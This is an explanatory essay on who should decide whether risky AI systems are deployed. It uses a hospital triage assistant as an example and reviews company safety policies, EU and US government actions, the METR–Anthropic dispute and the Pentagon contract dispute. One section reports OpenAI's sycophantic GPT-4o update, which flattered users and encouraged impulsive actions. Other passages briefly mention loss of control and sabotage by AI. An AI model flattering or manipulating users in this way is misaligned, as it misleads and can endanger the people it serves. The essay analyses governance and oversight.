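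Requiring everyone's actual consent would protect people more, but it would block almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the likely result "a society of stalemates", in which any resident can forbid the others to drive. Shrader-Frechette, however, thinks it is wrong to impose a significant risk of death on people who have not freely agreed to it, because no payment can compensate a dead person. An emergency department would struggle to follow that principle with or without AI, since an unconscious patient can't agree to be ranked by nurses or by an AI system.

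Giving authority to those who bear the risk also requires knowing who they are, and incident records help only to a limited extent. *AI Harmonics* analysed reports of harm from AI, found that political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and treats this as a reason to address them first. But its measure describes how incidents cluster on a ranked scale of severity, so it doesn't show which people were harmed or how many. Severity labels are also unreliable, because curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently. Incident records also don't show how many people used the same systems unharmed.

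The finding about political harm also complicates the argument from exposure, because a loss of public trust affects citizens who may never have used the system. The argument would therefore give nearly everyone a say.

### Those who will answer for the harm

A party that must pay for the harm its mistakes cause has a reason to avoid them. This gives a hospital that must compensate injured patients a claim to decide whether to deploy the triage assistant. A developer would strengthen its own claim by accepting liability. Douglas and colleagues describe how Microsoft took on some of its customers' risk by promising to pay their legal costs if material they had made with certain of its AI tools infringed copyright.

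But the harm may never be traced. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly ever occurs otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. That increase shows up in the statistics, but doctors can't tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which is too small an increase to distinguish from random variation. Emergency departments already misjudge some patients, so the hospital might never have to answer for a few more injuries caused by the assistant.

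Liability can also make a hospital too cautious, if it pays for injuries the assistant causes but not for injuries in a long queue.

Douglas and colleagues separate accountability, which means having to explain a decision, from blame. If a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian, its developer owes an explanation. The developer deserves blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and failed to take effective precautions. The distinction preserves part of the argument, because a hospital can explain why it accepted a risk even if nobody can trace a particular injury to it. But owing patients an explanation doesn't give the hospital the sole right to decide.

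### Elected bodies

A legislature can represent people whom no hospital could consult individually, and voters can replace its members. It can also set the same limit for every hospital. Without a legal limit, a hospital that badly wanted the assistant could raise its own limit from 5% to 25%, and even the patients' estimate would then fall within it.

If a majority decides, it may accept a risk that falls mainly on other people. Shrader-Frechette finds a safeguard in the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which she reads as requiring safe surroundings for each person. On that reading, the government can't sacrifice a minority's health to raise the average.

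Public officials may also fail to act. In 1973 there was strong evidence that a toxic chemical had got into cattle feed in Michigan, but the state's agriculture department denied the farmers' claims, and newspapers didn't report the story in detail for another two years. Nine million people ate contaminated meat. Elections correct such failures slowly, and few people will vote based on candidates' views on hospital software.

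A legislature could set the limit, define a serious injury and specify the evidence a hospital needs, then leave hospitals to apply those rules to each product. Choosing the rules is largely a question of value, on which experts have the least advantage over everyone else.

### The three-party model

In 2007 the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed a model for examining decisions about risk. It asks how far the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the people exposed to the risk are the same people. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply it to a new kind of nuclear plant and set out its seven questions. The hospital might answer them like this:

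| Question | Triage assistant |
|---|---|
| How far do the people at risk benefit from it? | Most wait less, but those who need an interpreter may not |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful, if one small group bears most of the danger |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes, a nurse could check every interpreted case |
| How far do the people at risk decide about it? | Very little, unless the patients' panel has some authority |
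| Do they have all the relevant information? | Only if the hospital publishes the test results |
| Are there people at risk whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, such as unconscious patients |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's risk? | Yes, through shorter queues and lower costs |

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand connect the last question with trust, because a decision-maker who profits from risks that other people bear may lose credibility. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) later turned the model into a three-step procedure: identify everyone's roles, look for troubling combinations of roles, then weigh the risks and benefits for individuals and how those risks and benefits are distributed.

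The model is mainly useful for showing where a decision needs defending. Given the answers above, the hospital would have to explain why it alone should decide about a danger that it profits from and patients bear. The model doesn't produce a verdict, because what counts as fair depends on the moral theory behind the answers, and people may see compensation for a risk as a bribe.

### Dependence and domination

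Douglas and colleagues argue that a risky decision can wrong people even if no accident follows. They borrow the idea of domination from political theory, where it means having arbitrary power over others. A company dominates people by imposing a risk on them if they depend on its decisions, have less power than it does and cannot control that risk.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a robotaxi service in a suburb. Passengers depend on the company's software, but they have chosen to ride and the company is accountable to them, so it doesn't dominate them. Pedestrians and other drivers never made that choice. They can campaign for a ban, and traffic law sets some limits, but otherwise they have no control over how the cars behave. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the company does dominate these pedestrians and drivers.

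An emergency patient is somewhere in between. She can complain to the hospital, but she may have arrived by ambulance, and someone with chest pain can hardly go to another hospital to avoid the software. The hospital also depends on the developer, especially if an update can change the rankings after the hospital has approved them.

Domination can end without giving patients the last word. Power is no longer arbitrary if effective rules known to everyone limit it, or if the people at risk have authorised someone to decide for them and can hold that person to account. A published risk limit, a right to a nurse's ranking and an outside body with the power to suspend the assistant would all help. A patients' panel chosen by the hospital would help less, because patients would not have authorised it.

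It is hard to tell how much protection would be enough. Traffic law already limits what a robotaxi may do, yet Douglas and colleagues still count other road users as dominated.

### Averages and vetoes

Averaging the three estimates gives 8% and keeps the assistant off, while a majority vote among the same parties would switch it on. Both methods are based only on total risk, so they can miss a risk concentrated on a few people. Suppose the developer improves the assistant and everyone now agrees on 4%. The hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 need an interpreter. If the risk is spread evenly, each patient faces a risk of about 1 in 250,000. If it falls entirely on the 500, each of them faces a risk of about 1 in 12,500, twenty times as high, but the total is still 4% and both methods would still allow the assistant to be deployed.

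The *Risk* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a starker example. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death results in 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance results in one. Minimising expected deaths alone means exposing the one person to the 90% chance, which many people would reasonably refuse to do. The hospital could guard against this by setting a separate limit for each group of patients.

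Giving every party a veto would also protect a minority, and here the patients would use theirs to block the assistant. But each additional veto makes a mistaken refusal more likely. If each party wrongly objects to a good system 10% of the time, independently of the others, three parties will block 27% of good systems and ten parties will block 65%. A party could also threaten to object until the others offered it something. And blocking the assistant may not be the safer choice, because people also get worse in the existing queue.

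A narrower veto would avoid some of this. The hospital could reserve it for groups that bear an unusually large share of the danger, and require them to say what they fear. Patients who need an interpreter could then delay the assistant's deployment until the developer had tested it on interpreted conversations, without having to prove it would fail.

### Divided authority

Each party could instead answer the question it knows most about. Suppose 1,000 gravely ill patients arrive each year. The developer finds that the assistant ranks 2% of them too low, the hospital finds that its nurses miss 5% of those mistakes, and its doctors estimate that 4% of the missed mistakes lead to a serious injury. The expected number of injuries in a year is

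1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.04

or about a 4% chance of one, which is under the limit. The patients' panel then points out that 200 of the 1,000 need an interpreter and that the developer left them out of its tests. A new test finds that the assistant ranks 10% of them too low, so the figure becomes

(800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.10) × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.072

or about 7%, which is over the limit. The patients have changed the decision without having to estimate a probability themselves.

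The weakness of this arrangement is capture, in which a party with a stake in the result gains control of the process. If the developer alone decides which conversations to test, it can keep the figure at 4%. This can happen without dishonesty, because a person's role can bias which evidence seems relevant to them. An outside tester would make capture harder. Somebody also has to decide who answers which question, and whether a 4% risk is acceptable. No party can claim the right to decide what risk is acceptable by claiming to know the answer best.

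### The burden of proof

Shrader-Frechette compares the mistake of rejecting a safe new technology, which mainly costs the producer money, with the mistake of accepting a dangerous one, which can kill members of the public. She thinks accepting a dangerous technology is usually worse, because the public has less information and less money to protect itself with, while producers and users of the technology receive most of the benefit. Anyone who wants to protect the producer rather than the public should therefore have to justify that choice.

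This reverses a habit that experts may bring from research, where scientists demand strong evidence before they accept that an effect exists. That habit limits false findings, but a regulator who shared it would ignore many real dangers for lack of proof. The precautionary principle in European law is a milder correction that allows governments to act on a scientifically plausible threat to health or the environment before the evidence is conclusive.

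When there is little evidence, the burden of proof can decide whether a system is deployed. If the patients had to prove the triage assistant dangerous, a year's trial at one hospital would rarely help them, because it would most likely end without an injury. If the developer and the hospital had to show with 95% confidence that the risk was under 5%, a trial with no serious injuries would have to cover 59 hospitals for a year. Even if the developer's estimate of 1% is right, a trial of that size has only a 55% chance of ending without a serious injury. A larger trial could meet the same standard despite an injury or two, but it would put more patients at risk.

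A strict burden of proof could therefore keep a good system out of use for years. Shrader-Frechette answers the objection that this harms the economy by arguing that nobody may use the public as a mere means to other people's prosperity, and that disasters are also expensive. Her reply works better for a chemical plant than for a triage assistant, because patients lose if the hospital rejects software that would have shortened dangerous waits. Patients also gain from such software, so a rule that puts the burden on "whoever gains" doesn't clearly pick out the developer and the hospital.

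The hospital could gather some evidence without endangering anyone by running the assistant silently while nurses ranked patients as before. Comparing the two sets of rankings would show how often the software went wrong, but not how carefully nurses would check it once they relied on it.

### People who never use the system

Some people at risk have no part in the decision. If the assistant leaves a patient with measles in a crowded waiting room, a visitor may catch it. The visitor isn't on the patients' panel or in the developer's tests, so averaging the three parties' estimates may leave out that danger, and giving each party a veto doesn't protect the visitor directly. Putting the burden of proof on the hospital helps the visitor only if the hospital has to show that the assistant is safe for everyone it could hurt, including people it never ranks.

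Douglas and colleagues warn of moral hazard in such cases, where a party takes more risks when it benefits and someone else bears the danger. Hansson's idea of exchange can justify some of these risks. The visitor may need the emergency department next year and would then gain from the shorter queue. The justification is weaker for robotaxis on a street whose residents can't afford to ride in them, unless the cars also make the street safer.

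An elected council can represent those residents, because they can vote even if they never take a robotaxi, but the rest of the city can easily outvote one street. A regulator that neither profits from the service nor bears its risks may be more impartial, but the residents then depend on the regulator as well as the company. Future generations cannot vote, join a panel or say what they would accept, so Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand recommend a high standard of operation for nuclear plants, with plants designed to resist accidents or to allow a quick response if one happens.

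## Who decides in practice, and what happens when assessors disagree?

A hospital can refuse to use a triage assistant, but it usually has no say in whether the underlying AI model goes on sale. The model's developer decides that, mostly under rules it wrote for itself, though European and American officials have recently gained some power over the decision. In the public disputes so far, the party with the power to decide has also chosen how much weight to give everyone else's judgment, and nobody has used a pooling rule or a vote.

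### Company procedures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, handles catastrophic risks. Its own experts assess the models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the directors.

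Anthropic may argue that a dangerous model is acceptable because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the two executives cannot approve the report alone, and the board and the Trust must approve it too. The extra check makes sense because a company under commercial pressure could use the argument to excuse almost anything. However, the directors are also responsible for the company's success, so they may feel the same pressure.

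The Risk Report has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits to the world justify it. The same two executives therefore make the final decision on both a factual question and a value judgment. The approval procedure includes no step for customers or the public to take part in either.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These measures let employees object, but don't let them stop a release.

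Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides and may reject the recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies judge whether the case for a model's safety is good enough. Both companies separate the people who advise from those who decide, but the advisers and decision-makers all work for the company or sit on its board.

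Companies can also change their own rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may well be true, but the change makes the strictest limits depend on what competitors do. Any further change needs the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

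### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as possible sources of "systemic risk", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

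A developer that follows this chapter defines in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It then assesses the model, compares the result with those levels and sends a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

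The developer decides first whether to release a model, because the AI Office does not approve models beforehand. If the Office later finds the developer's reasoning inadequate, the Commission can demand more information, ask for stronger safeguards, fine the company or have the model taken off the market.

Affected people play a small part in these decisions. The code lists dialogue with them as one way a developer may monitor a model after release, which is too late to influence the decision to release it. Article 27 of the AI Act does not oblige deployers to consult them either.

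### American intervention in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) explains that the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The agencies must then design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model is covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

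Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The controls barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

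Two think tanks with quite different politics reached much the same conclusion about these events. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the arrangement was in practice an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's open questions still included which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

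Transformer's opinion piece *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but calls the way the administration used that power arbitrary. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues more broadly that the administration prefers to govern through wide executive discretion instead of ordinary procedures. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

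The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the government was right. Officials may have had classified evidence that the models were dangerous, and publishing the details of a cyber test could help attackers. But without revealing the test, the government could publish who makes the decision, what standard they apply and how a company can appeal.

Customers had no formal role in this. A hospital whose triage assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model for almost three weeks, however it judged the risk. It would have needed a second model, or enough nurses to rank every patient. Suddenly removing a system that staff rely on creates dangers that a test of cyber capabilities would not measure.

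### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite doubts among its own testers. The update did well in offline tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who had talked with the model at length, thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

In an account published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said that when deciding whether to release an update, it had to choose between good test results and what it regarded as testers' subjective impressions. It went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong choice. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

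The good results were weak evidence against the testers' concern, because none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The testers had not been asked to look for it specifically either, but their conversations gave them a chance to notice it. Averaging all the results would not have helped much. If nine tests measure mathematics or coding and one tester notices flattery, good scores on the nine tests do not make the flattery any less likely.

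User ratings had a different weakness, because a thumbs-up shows that a person liked an answer, not that it was good for them. If a flattering version of the model pleases 999 people and persuades one to stop taking essential medicine, its average rating goes up. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Affected users had, in a sense, helped train and approve the model, but nobody had asked them about risk.

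OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence came from conversations rather than measurements. It also planned to let some users try new versions and comment before a general release. Giving testers something close to a veto will delay some harmless updates. That seems reasonable for a product with hundreds of millions of users, since waiting a few days to investigate a vague concern does little harm compared with a bad release.

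### METR and Anthropic

Anthropic and the evaluator METR disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic treats this speedup as a risk because models that improve quickly could become dangerous before anyone has prepared for them. Under its policy, the company reaches a threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve, and if automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

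METR had already criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) published one review of the report as it stood in late April and another that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still pointed to the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

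The next report, from August, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, reports that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, partly because its models had become so capable that its best tests could no longer distinguish between them. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

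The estimates that Brinsa reports from this dispute, and from METR's longer investigation that autumn, were close together but very uncertain:

| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Public August report | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of test scores, to October | About 1.9, with a margin from 1.5 to 2.8 |
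| The same analysis with other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Judgment of most of METR's team, October | About 2 |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has almost no practical significance. In an example from Anthropic's policy, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, so doubled progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. At 1.97 times the normal rate, the increase would be about 76-fold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is fair, because the public wording placed the company clearly below the threshold when its evidence was not precise enough to show which side it was on.

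In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past that threshold and the public version omits important information. A company that underestimates how much its R&D is accelerating can therefore delay a mandatory outside review. In this case, METR already had access because Anthropic had voluntarily arranged a review.

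#### What METR could see and publish

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

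Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Readers have to trust METR for much of the case, although METR's staff did not all agree and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3. Independent review replaces some trust in the company with trust in the reviewer, which is an improvement if the reviewer has less to gain from the answer.

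The terms of a review can make that independence look weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their work on another part of the August report, though it did not use the veto or redact anything. But a reader who sees only published reviews cannot tell how many critical ones a company would allow. Anthropic's policy now bars formal outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and lets them publish anything except confidential information. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes).

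#### Anthropic's change of position

In the week METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

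METR's conclusion did not bind Anthropic, and no rule specified how to combine the two judgments. It is unclear whether METR changed the company's mind, since the earlier filing shows that Anthropic already held a close view. Anthropic also did not fully concede METR's point about July in its announcement. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without agreeing that the August report had been wrong.

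### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A deployer may want stricter limits on an AI system than its supplier does, as a hospital might, or looser ones, as the US Department of Defense did in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic supplied Claude to the department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes.

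Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each exception. He thought current AI models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, a claim that tests could support or undermine. He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. The department denied planning either use. It argued mainly that the law and the government, not a private supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do.

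Better evidence about how often Claude would misidentify a target could have narrowed this dispute, but the two sides would still have disagreed about who was entitled to decide whether that error rate was acceptable. The department could point to an elected president and to Congress. Anthropic could reply that no law obliges a company to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about millions of people.

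The sides did not reach an agreement. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would restrict its business with military contractors. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

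The quarrel also affected how people saw the export controls in June. Transformer's commentator suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic and was not seriously alarmed by Fable 5. That suspicion is not evidence of a motive. But the government was in an awkward position, because it had been a customer that wanted fewer restrictions from Anthropic and was now also judging whether Anthropic's models were safe to release.

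The outcome depended more on bargaining power than on anyone's estimate of risk. The department could turn to another supplier and threaten Anthropic's other business, while Anthropic could refuse the contract and go to court. Most deployers have much less influence. A hospital that objected to a large AI company's terms would probably have to accept them or buy another product. The people whom surveillance or autonomous weapons might harm took no part in the negotiations.

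### Reliance on companies' own assessments

Critics of current AI rules draw on older research about regulation to argue that regulators leave too much risk assessment to the companies that build and use AI. Writing about labour and environmental standards in 2009, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that companies lack independence, have little expertise in questions of value and do not represent people beyond those they do business with. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger argued in 2006 that routines that make a company efficient can also filter out the risk information a regulator wants it to find.

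The critics want outside experts and affected groups to help decide where and how to reduce a risk, instead of commenting on a finished assessment. They also think testing a model by itself misses harms that arise from how people use it. For example, a chatbot that follows its safety training in short conversations can follow it less reliably in long ones. A company could discover this on its own, but people who counsel distressed users might have told it earlier what to look for.

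Other scholars, including Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, think company self-assessment is the only realistic approach, because companies have far more expertise and resources than regulators. Companies also have the records. During METR's eleven-week investigation, its staff needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what some measurements meant. An evaluator who saw only the released models would not have known how long employees had already been using newer ones.

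But the same investigation shows that outsiders can acquire much of this knowledge if a company lets them. The main obstacle was permission, which a law could require companies to give. A published training method could help a less careful competitor, but a regulator could review the evidence confidentially. Companies also don't always notice their own failures. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it had overlooked at the time. An outside inspector might not have found the gap any sooner, but would have had less reason to assume that the safeguard was working.

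Anthropic itself recommends in its policy that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is adequate. Until then, it suggests, auditors or standards bodies could do this by voluntary agreement. The American interventions in June suggest that such a body would need published standards and some independence from the government's own contracts.

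A hospital would learn little about its triage assistant from even a strong outside check on developers. Anthropic's low risk ratings refer to catastrophes such as weapons attacks or sabotage by AI systems, not to how the software handles a patient who speaks through an interpreter. The critics would have others assess developers' systemic risks and have deployers assess their own uses. A hospital is well placed to do that, but it too would be judging its own work unless it gave patients and outside reviewers access to the results.
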